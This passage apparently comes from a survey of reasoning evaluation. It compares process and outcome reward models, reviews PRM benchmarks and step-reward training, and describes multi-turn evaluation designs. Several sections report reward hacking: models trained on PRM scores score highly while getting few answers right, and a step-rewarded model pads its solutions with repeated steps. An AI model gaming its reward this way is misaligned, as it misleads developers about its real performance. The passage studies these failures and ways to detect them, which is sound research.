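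The scores were noisy for early steps, when the model could not yet predict the answer well. Using rollouts for part of the labeling raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 but reduced the time saved to 70%. The method also measures progress rather than correctness, so a step where the model guesses the right answer could get a high score.

Developers can also collect fewer step labels and add right/wrong labels for whole solutions, which are easier to get. Gan and colleagues used only 20% of PRM800K and added three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels. Their PRM carries its score over from one step to the next, so the outcome label also trains how it scores earlier steps.

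### Testing whether a PRM finds the first error

ProcessBench gives a PRM 3,400 solutions and asks for the first wrong step, or a verdict that every step is correct. For a PRM that outputs numbers, the usual method is to take the first step that scores below 0.5. If a is the share of flawed solutions where it picks exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts, then

score = 2ab / (a + b)

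Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, but PaperBench uses a different F1 for its graders. The ProcessBench score stays low if either share is low. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions in the hardest set but located only 4.0% of the errors. Its ProcessBench score is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two shares is 49.5.

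PRMBench uses planted errors instead of natural ones. Language models wrote faulty steps of particular types, and people checked that each step fitted its type. The benchmark can therefore show which types of error a PRM misses, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. The PRM from Duan and colleagues scored 65.5 on PRMBench.

Both benchmarks cover only mathematics, so Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. They scored it the same way as ProcessBench and tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models on both. The table includes results for three of the general models with extended thinking turned on.

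| Model | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| VersaPRM | PRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General | 84.4 | 64.4 |

The best PRM comes close to GPT-5.5 on mathematics but falls far behind on science and logic. Universal-PRM was trained only on mathematics, while VersaPRM, which is similar in size, was also trained on other subjects. VersaPRM beats Universal-PRM on LSR-Ben despite a much lower ProcessBench score. A high ProcessBench score is therefore poor evidence that a PRM will work on a subject like chemistry.

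PRMs and general models also tend to make different mistakes. On flawed solutions in LSR-Ben, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of cases and flagged an earlier, correct step in 22.7%. Four general models, without extended thinking, missed the first error in 26.6% and flagged too early in 28.6%. GPT-5.5 flagged too early most often, in 41.7% of flawed solutions, so a team that uses it to find errors should expect many false alarms.

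The human labels are also imperfect. In LSR-Ben, one of the three annotators still disagreed on 23.6% of the solutions after those who disagreed had read one another's reasons and had a chance to change their minds. Small differences between the top models may therefore reflect disputed labels as much as skill.

A PRM can also do well on average while relying too much on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' larger PRM located the error in about 66% of the 521 ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a flawed step, and their smaller one did so in about 56%. Four of the other PRMs they tested each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, a sign that these models were mostly judging the answer. Developers need no new labels to check where their own PRM gives its lowest scores.

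## Comparing process and outcome reward models

A process reward model can be good at choosing among finished solutions but still work poorly as a training reward. Whether its step labels are worth their extra cost therefore depends on how developers use its scores.

### Choosing solutions in mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on human-written worked solutions and had it write 96 solutions to each test problem. A reward model scored each solution, and they selected the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

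| How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models did much better than a majority vote but barely differed from each other. Human raters checked 200 solutions with right answers for each method, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. The near-tie is also weak evidence about PRMs in general, because the team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions and their PRM started as a copy of the ORM.

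Although the ORM was trained only on right/wrong labels for final answers, its predictions matched human judgments of the steps more often (85% of the time) than they matched those labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because faulty steps in other fields are more likely to lead to a good result.

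*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when this happens. If the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, the written reasoning of a checker that predicts outcomes accurately must contain information about the steps. If the steps only loosely determine the outcome, the checker can predict well without tracking them.

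In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained the PRM on far more data, using the PRM800K step labels. Reward models built on GPT-4 chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The PRM chose a right answer on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM on 72.4% and a majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

But the two models had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was more than ten times as large as the PRM's, which consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers. They trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. One set learned from the large PRM's step labels, another from its judgment of the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

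The models trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every training set size. But the ORMs trained on the large PRM's judgments beat those trained on answer checks, which mark a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if its final answer is right. So part of a PRM's advantage over an ordinary ORM comes from more accurate labels, and the rest comes from labels that show where the error is.

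The first version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) explains why locating the error helps. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so labeling one "wrong" adds little information, and an ORM has to infer which step was wrong. The paper attributes the earlier tie on GSM8K to the amount of data. In its experiments, a PRM trained on a few step labels performed about as well as an ORM trained on many outcome labels, and did better only when trained on more step labels.

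The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, getting 72.9% right compared with the ORM's 63.8%. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than a majority vote. These subjects still involve a lot of calculation, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

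### The comparison across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study of 14 subjects, including law, health and history. They compared four types of reward model, because ORMs and PRMs can each output a number directly or write out a check first. The ORM that writes a check reasons about the solution and then answers whether it is correct. The PRM that writes a check labels each step as correct or incorrect and stops at the first one it labels incorrect.

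Even in mathematics, where the models learned from PRM800K, step-by-step grading had an advantage only among the models that output numbers. There, the PRM generally beat the ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Both written types did better than the number-output models, and the written ORM was slightly ahead of the written PRM.

Lee and colleagues made the other comparison on MMLU-Pro, whose questions each have ten answer options. A language model labeled the steps.

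| Type of reward model | Choosing solutions in mathematics | Choosing solutions across 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Number-output ORM | Weakest | About level with the number-output PRM |
| Number-output PRM | Better than the number-output ORM | About level with the number-output ORM |
| Written ORM | Slightly ahead of the written PRM | Best |
| Written PRM | Better than both number-output types | Well behind |

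The order across subjects stayed the same when other language models wrote the solutions. Lee and colleagues give two main explanations: noisy step labels and long solutions.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K and retrained the models. The number-output PRM got much worse, which suggests that errors in the automatic labels were why it lost its lead in the other subjects. The written PRM was robust to the flipped labels, so noise alone can't explain why it fell behind.

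The written PRM's training data offers a better explanation. To build this data, Lee and colleagues had a model write checks of solutions and kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the labels. A check for the ORM had to match one label, but a check for the PRM had to match the label of every step up to the first error, so checks of long solutions were often discarded. Across the 14 subjects, this left 171,780 checks for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM, and the PRM's came disproportionately from short solutions. In mathematics, the two had almost equal numbers. Some of the written PRM's disadvantage may therefore come from how its data was collected rather than from step-by-step grading itself.

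### How small errors add up over long solutions

Long solutions are also harder for a PRM to grade because it has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags each correct step with probability 2%, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if it flags any step. A solution whose T steps are all correct then passes with probability 0.98^T.

| Steps in a sound solution | Chance that it passes |
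|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

To pass 82% of sound 100-step solutions, the PRM would have to flag only 0.2% of correct steps, a tenth as many.

If all the candidates are about equally long, these errors affect them similarly and the PRM may still choose well. It is more likely to choose badly when lengths vary. Suppose a 10-step solution contains one wrong step, which the PRM misses 30% of the time. The solution passes with probability 0.3 × 0.98^9, or 25%, so it is more likely to pass than a sound 100-step solution. If the false flags cluster in a few solutions, though, more of the sound ones will pass than this calculation predicts.

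Lee and colleagues prove a version of this effect. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit. But the theorem assumes that the random part of the ORM's error doesn't grow with length, so it can't show that ORMs avoid the effect in practice.

The experiments support the claim more clearly for the written PRM than for the number-output PRM. The written PRM improved less over a majority vote in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61 between length and improvement. The number-output PRM's correlation was −0.06, effectively zero. The ORMs' correlations were positive, at 0.32 and 0.40, but with only 14 subjects they could be due to chance.

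Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs reject solutions that make a mistake and then recover. They tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs did badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. However, this group includes both solutions that correct their mistakes and solutions whose errors happen to cancel. A PRM is right to reject the equation with two sign errors, because its reasoning is flawed, but this test counts the rejection as a mistake. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they detected more of these flaws.

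When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome reward models' accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have been using the steps and not just relying on familiar answers.

The study evaluates reward models only by final answers, and with ten options per question, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The results are good evidence about choosing right answers in these subjects, but they don't show which type of reward model is best at choosing sound reasoning.

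### Newer reward models

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested many open reward models on choosing the best of up to 128 solutions per problem. The table shows the share of problems for which each model chose a solution with the right answer from 128 candidates.

| Reward model | What it scores | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Whole solution | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
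| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Steps | 31.0% | 57.5% | 23.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | Steps | 66.6% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Agentic Verifier (4 billion parameters) | Whole solution, after checking steps | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The PRMs differ from one another more than the best PRM differs from the best model that scores whole solutions, so knowing that a model is a PRM is a poor guide to its quality. The table also doesn't compare PRMs and ORMs fairly, because several of the models listed as ORMs learned general human preferences about responses instead of whether mathematics answers are correct.

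The Agentic Verifier combines features of both types. It checks a solution forwards from the question and backwards from the answer, runs Python code to test calculations, and then gives one verdict on the whole solution. Its reinforcement learning reward depends only on whether that verdict matches the known outcome, so it can examine individual steps without human step labels. On MATH-500, it chose a right answer 6.6 percentage points more often than Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model of similar size without this training. The AIME results are less informative because the Agentic Verifier leads the Qwen PRM by two problems on a 30-problem test.

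### Step scores as a training reward

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study, so their results don't show whether a PRM makes a good training reward. Uesato and colleagues tested this. In each round, their model wrote solutions, the reward determined which to keep, and the model trained on those. The PRM version scored 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the best one. Every system in the table also used a reward model to choose its final answers.

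| Starting point | Training reward | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | Answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few examples in the prompt | ORM score | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Training on worked solutions | Answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Training on worked solutions | ORM score | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on worked solutions | PRM score | 12.9% | 3.8% |

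The paper's best-known result, a drop in reasoning errors among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't compare process supervision with outcome supervision. The 14.0% is from PaLM, an earlier and larger model, and the system with 3.4% used an ORM's scores as its reward. It is fairer to compare the 12.4% in the first row with the 3.8% in the last.

Even there, the PRM contributed little, because systems that started from human worked solutions had low reasoning error whichever reward they used. Worked solutions are a form of process supervision, so the experiment suggests that information about steps improves reasoning, but not that a PRM's scores are a better reward than an ORM's. The individual rates are also uncertain. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters must agree that a solution is flawed, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

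A more recent experiment found a large advantage for rewarding steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

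| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers | Logically valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

The 10-point gap in final-answer accuracy is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but it may not hold for larger models or harder problems. A small model fails more often, so it has more to gain from a reward for partly correct work. Giving the step reward 10% of the weight produced worse results than leaving it out. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, though differences between training runs could also explain this result.

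The study also didn't use a PRM. Its reward came from reference calculations, which are much harder to exploit than a learned model but exist only where someone has written a solution. This reward can also penalize a valid method that uses different calculations.

The model trained only on the step reward also reasoned worse. Only 22% of its traces were logically valid, compared with 60% for the model trained on the 90/10 mix. Its solutions were also much too long, often with repeated or contradictory steps. These percentages come from just 45 questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A small reward for the final answer may have been enough to discourage the model from collecting credit for steps that led nowhere.

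### Why developers are wary of PRMs as rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's decisions, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also concluded that rewarding a model with a PRM's scores inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that the PRM would need repeated retraining.

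Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the developers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it also happened with a reward model for helpfulness, and that such hacking can worsen performance on complex reasoning. This is useful evidence from a team that trained a leading model of its time, but it comes from one team's experience, not a controlled comparison.

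*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that the risk is serious, finding that language models trained only on PRM scores reached scores above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of answers right. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the test used a small model and difficult competition problems. But a developer who watched only the PRM's scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

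One remedy is to make step scores depend on the outcome check. In the strictest version, they would count only for attempts that pass. A wrong answer would then earn no reward, however good its steps looked, but the model would still learn nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

*VeriGate*, by contrast, uses the checker's grades whenever some attempts at a problem pass and others fail, and uses the PRM only when all of them fail. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the training problems from MATH, so the PRM has a substantial role.

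For these problems, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If an attempt's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their credits are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Training compares each credit with the average for all attempts at the problem, so if a PRM inflates every credit by the same amount, the inflation has no effect. But this still leaves a loophole, since early steps in a long attempt can earn more credit simply because more steps follow them.

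The table shows average accuracy over the six mathematics tests in the study, calculated from its published results.

| Training reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only, as one score per solution | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| The same PRM score, but only when all attempts fail | 26.7% | Not reported |
| VeriGate's step credits without the checker | 21.7% | Not reported |
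| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from giving the checker priority over the PRM. Using the PRM only on problems where every attempt failed raised the small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more elaborate step credits added only about one point. The PRM-only reward did little damage to the larger model, so "inevitably" may overstate the risk, but a longer training run would give a model more chances to find the PRM's errors.

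The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12% over the checker alone, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Part of the larger model's improvement is one extra problem out of 30 on AIME.

Developers can look for reward hacking by scoring the trained model's solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. In the VeriGate study, the model trained only on PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but 0.03 on the second. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 on the training PRM and 0.14 on the second. Both models got fewer than 2% of answers right in this comparison, so checking answers alone would not have shown this difference.

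### Whether outcome labels can be enough

A theoretical result suggests that step labels may be less necessary than they seem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a learner that has a fixed set of attempts and sees only the total reward for each. The learner can estimate a reward for every step by finding values whose sums match the totals. If H is the number of steps and n the number of attempts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average reward of a new model is at most a constant times

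H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the attempts cover what the new model does. The error shrinks as the learner collects more attempts and grows with the number of steps, but not exponentially.

Suppose an attempt has a setup and a calculation, each worth 1 point if correct. One attempt scores 2, and another with the same setup but a different calculation scores 1. The second calculation must have earned 1 point less than the first, even though nobody labeled it.

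The theorem depends on three main premises:

- **Additive rewards:** the total is the sum of the rewards for the steps.
- **Good coverage:** the existing attempts include the situations and actions that the new model will choose, and include them often enough.
- **A suitable set of candidates:** the true reward function is among those the learner considers.

The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. In a game, many different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the learner can combine what it learned from all of them. When a language model writes a solution, its situation at each point is the entire text so far, which few other attempts share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage disappears in this case, because covering the situations means covering whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20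 particular steps, it is about a million times (2^20) as likely to write the whole solution.

The problem with additive rewards is worse with pass/fail grades. If the two-part attempt above earns 1 only when both parts are correct, every attempt with a bad setup scores 0, so those attempts give the learner no information about the calculation.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes how many more attempts a learner needs when it receives one total reward instead of a reward for each step. If the total is the sum of the step rewards, the number of attempts grows by an extra factor of H, the number of steps, so a 20-step task could need on the order of 20 times as many. But if success requires every step to be right, the number needed may grow like 2^H, or about a million for 20 steps, even when the attempts cover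 each individual step well.

These theorems describe worst cases. A language model that already passes a third of its attempts gets plenty of information from outcome labels, while one that almost never passes is closer to the situation Ren and Xie describe. Both theorems also assume a fixed set of attempts, whereas most reinforcement learning for language models generates new attempts during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied that setting and found outcome rewards almost as efficient as step rewards under a coverage condition. It also found problems where learners that see only outcomes need exponentially more attempts.

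For developers who do want step rewards, Jia and colleagues also prove that progress, the change in the chance of reaching the right answer, is a valid reward whichever model writes the continuations used to measure it. Rewarding reachability, the chance itself, can lead to the wrong behaviour.

The garden problem shows why. Its four steps made progress of 0.125, 0, −0.625 and 0.75, which add up to 0.25, the difference between the final chance of success, 1, and the starting chance, 0.75. The reachability scores add up to 3.0, and a model could raise that total to 3.875 by repeating step 2. Rewarding progress instead would give the repeated step nothing, because it makes no progress. This protection depends on measuring progress accurately.

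## Evaluating reasoning through multi-turn dialogue

Reward models and rubrics usually grade a model's response to a complete question. In ordinary use, people leave out details, object to a step or have to do part of the work themselves. Multi-turn tests reproduce these situations, and most follow one of three designs.

| Design | What happens | What it can show that a single answer can't |
|---|---|---|
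| Gradual disclosure | A simulated user reveals the task one detail at a time | Whether the model keeps track of information and revises early guesses |
| Examination | An examiner asks follow-up questions or gives hints | Whether the model can defend a right step or repair a wrong one, and how much help it needs |
| Joint work | The model and a simulated user solve a problem together, using software tools | Whether the model asks for what is missing and gives instructions that someone else can follow |

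### Revealing the task piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) turned ordinary test questions into conversations. In one question, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered 3 hours and have to revise its answer.

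The procedure has five steps:

1. Split a question with a known answer into separate pieces of information, starting with the overall goal.
2. Check that the pieces together contain the same information as the original.
3. Send the first piece to the model. After each reply, a simulated user reveals at most one more.
4. Whenever the model proposes an answer, extract it and check it.
5. Stop at the first right answer, or when no pieces are left.

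Laban and colleagues split 600 questions from six kinds of task into pieces and tested 15 models, running each question ten times per model. They compared the conversations with two single-message versions, one giving the original question and the other listing the same pieces. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

| Task | Original question | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
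|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of many documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores in the conversations were on average 39% lower than the original scores. Scores with the single-message list were 95.1% of the original, so rewording explains little of the drop. The stopping rule also favors the conversations, because a model can try an answer at every turn but only once with a single message.

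Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lower ability. For each question, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's best case and the 10th percentile as its worst. The best case fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled. But on the four pass/fail tasks (the first four in the table), this pattern follows partly from how the measures are calculated. If a model goes from passing a question every time to passing it in 5 of 10 runs, its best case stays at 100 and its worst case falls to 0, so the whole decline counts as unreliability.

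Another experiment tested whether models had forgotten the early pieces. The simulated user listed all the pieces again in one last message, which raised GPT-4o's average on the pass/fail tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it saw the list with no conversation before it, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered its score even after it had all the facts in one place. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early and then build on their own wrong answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct test of this, in which a model answers with and without its own earlier replies in view.

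The main test is somewhat artificial because few people reveal a task in six or seven separate messages. Laban and colleagues therefore split 31 questions into two to eight pieces and found that even two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

Newer models still have the problem. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the single-message list, while the 39% is relative to the original question. Measured against the list, the 2025 loss was about 36% (1 − 0.61/0.951). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, and models released since February may do better.

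### Making the model ask

In that test, the model receives the information whether or not it asks for it. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models have to find it themselves. In one of the five tasks, a model asks ten questions about a simulated user's taste in movies and then recommends a movie from a new list. In another, it sends up to 18 inputs to hidden logic circuits and then predicts their output for every possible input. The other three are word games, including a version of Twenty Questions in which the model holds the secret word and loses if it contradicts itself.

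In all five tasks, a program plays the other side of the conversation and scores the result. In the movie task, for example, the score depends on how high the recommended movie ranks in the simulated user's preferences. Using a program avoids the errors a language model would make as user or grader, but it limits the test to conversations that fixed rules can handle.

Doing well in one kind of dialogue did not reliably predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of the Twenty Questions games but scored only 32.2% on the circuits. These models are from early 2025, so the specific scores are out of date.

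A poor recommendation can come from asking bad questions or from misusing the answers. To separate the two, Badola and colleagues had one model ask the questions and another make the recommendation. When the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro asked and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended, the score was 75.2%. When the models swapped roles, it was 75.7%. Both scores were higher than Flash's and lower than Pro's when each model did both jobs. The near-tie suggests that good questions mattered as much as a strong model at the last step, though Badola and colleagues emphasize the last step.

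### Follow-up questions and hints

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask why a step is valid, raise an objection or change one of the numbers. This can reveal a model that knows the answer but can't explain it. The examiner should challenge right steps as well as wrong ones, because a model that gives in to every objection would repair all its mistakes but also abandon its sound reasoning. The score should therefore count the right steps the model defends separately from the wrong steps it repairs.

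An examiner can also help the model being tested. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes an interviewer model that gives hints to a model working on a programming problem. People then rated each hint from 1 to 5 on whether it removed a specific obstacle without unnecessary detail.

A hint ladder turns the amount of help into a score:

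1. Before the test, write a series of hints from vague to specific, and set the credit for an answer after each one.
2. Ask the question without a hint.
3. If the answer is wrong, give the next hint and let the model try again.
4. Stop at the first right answer, or when the hints run out.

*WikiHint* (2024) describes a similar procedure with people, who tried 100 questions unaided and then read hints until they found the answer or gave up.

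In the earlier garden problem, the perimeter is 20 meters, the length is 2 meters more than the width and the correct area is 24 square meters. Suppose two models count only two of the rectangle's four sides, one length and one width, in the perimeter. They solve w + (w + 2) = 20, get a width of 9 and answer 99.

| Help given | Credit for a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Hint 1: "The perimeter includes all four sides." | 0.8 |
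| Hint 2: "Call the width w and write the length in terms of w." | 0.6 |
| Hint 3: "Solve 2w + 2(w + 2) = 20." | 0.4 |
| Hint 4: "The width is 4 meters." | 0.2 |

Model A corrects its equation after the first hint and scores 0.8, while Model B needs all four hints and scores 0.2. Pass/fail grading would give both models 0 for their unaided answers, although Model A is much closer to solving such problems on its own.

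Model B's 0.2 also shows the main weakness of the method, which is that hints can supply much of the reasoning even if they never state the answer. After the fourth hint, the model only has to multiply 4 by 6, because the examiner has already done the algebra. In *HintMR* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was given the solution and wrote step-by-step hints, which people checked to make sure they did not reveal the answer. With an average of 12 hints per problem, one small model solved 14 more of 29 competition problems than it did unaided.

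Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, found that more informative hints tended to give away more of the answer. They also compared hints written in advance with hints adapted to each learner's last answer. The 41 participants valued the adapted hints for leading efficiently to the answer, which is useful in tutoring but a drawback in an exam. Hints written in advance also suit an exam better because every model gets the same help.

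Examiners can test whether hints give away the answer by showing a model the hints without the question. If it can still produce the answer, the hints reveal too much. *HintEval* (2025) describes software that automatically measures this leakage and how far each hint narrows down the possible answers. After the last hint, examiners can change the numbers in the question and ask it again without hints to see whether the model learned the method.

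Extra attempts inflate the score even when the hints are useless. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a right answer on every attempt and the hints make no difference. Its unaided pass rate is 30%, but with the credits above its mean score would be

0.30 × (1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7² × 0.6 + 0.7³ × 0.4 + 0.7⁴ × 0.2) = 0.61

Control runs in which the examiner says only "That's wrong, try again" would show how much of the score comes from retrying. Results should also include the unaided pass rate, because the test writer has to judge how much each hint should affect the credit.

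### Working with a simulated user and tools

τ-bench's customer-service tasks combine conversation with action. The simulated user gets a goal and some facts, while the agent gets a policy and tools for looking up and changing records. They exchange messages until the conversation ends, and a program then compares the database with the expected result. The program also checks whether the agent told the customer everything the task requires.

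*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the simulated user also has tools. For example, if airplane mode is blocking a customer's data connection, the agent can't switch it off and has to ask the customer to check the phone, then explain what to do. The team built 2,285 tasks by combining small faults, each with its own setup, fix and check. They confirmed that each task was solved only after every fix had been made, which guards against an agent passing by doing part of the work.

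The design can separate reasoning from communication. In one version of the test, the agent controls the customer's tools and solves the problem alone. For models from early 2025, success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide the simulated user instead. These models could often work out how to fix a phone but failed to guide the user through the repair. The simulated user may account for some of the gap, since Barres and colleagues found that it made critical errors in 6% of these conversations.

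*τ-Knowledge* (2026) extends the approach to agents that must search through a collection of documents during the conversation. One condition gives the agent the right documents, so developers can see how much of the difficulty comes from finding them.

### Which turn to grade

A model's score on a conversation can depend heavily on which of its replies count. If it gives a wrong answer, then the right one, then talks itself out of it, it passes only if the second reply counts.

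| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all turns | 0.33 |
| Last turn only | 0 |
| Credit for a right answer at any turn | 1 |

Laban and colleagues give credit for a correct answer at any turn, because their conversations stop at the first one. *MAIGO* (2026) reuses the same kind of conversation but scores the final answer. This is closer to what a user ends up with, and it doesn't reward a lucky guess that the model later abandons. Scoring every turn for correctness makes little sense in this design, because most of the questions have no definite answer until the user has revealed the last piece of information.

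Turn-by-turn scores work better when the conversation has separate goals. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each checklist item 1, 0.5 or 0 and define a turn's score as the change in the total. Like the progress scores for reasoning steps, these scores give no extra credit for completing an item, undoing it and completing it again.

The best evidence on the choice comes from a test of crisis support, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). It contains 718 clinician-written conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm, most with three user messages. Each conversation has its own weighted rubric, with criteria such as naming a suitable crisis line. A panel of three model graders applies the rubric to the last reply.

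Rein and colleagues also tried to grade every turn. Three clinicians rated 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and their agreement was almost no better than chance (a kappa of about 0.03). The same clinicians' agreement on the rubric criteria for the last reply was 0.64. The team therefore withdrew the turn-by-turn results.

The low figure doesn't prove that experts can't judge individual turns. The clinicians made a general judgment of safety in one case and checked specific criteria in the other, so the questions differed as well as the turns. Kappa can also be very low when nearly all replies get the same rating, even if raters seldom disagree. A rubric for each turn might have worked better.

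In another comparison, the team credited a criterion if any reply in the conversation met it. On 1,500 judgments from 41 conversations, the model graders' agreement with the clinicians fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The change altered 202 verdicts, 193 of them from unmet to met. However, the team had told the clinicians to grade the last reply, so agreement was bound to be higher when the model graders did the same. Rein and colleagues acknowledge this and instead justify grading only the last reply by arguing that it is the one a user receives and that an abandoned earlier reply doesn't help.

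That argument holds for some criteria more than others. A crisis line named in the first reply is still on the user's screen two messages later, but reassurance may not help if the next reply contradicts it. The team read 200 conversations in which a model had recognized the crisis but missed a required resource. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had mentioned a way to get human help earlier but left it out of the last reply, which suggests that the distinction matters.

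As with checkpoints, designers can choose the rule separately for each criterion. Information that stays useful can count at any turn, a finished answer or plan should be right at the last turn, and a ban on harmful advice should apply to every turn. Rein and colleagues applied that last rule in their any-turn comparison.

### Errors made by the simulated user

A simulated user can reveal information too early, depart from its instructions or behave unlike a real person. Each of these can change the agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

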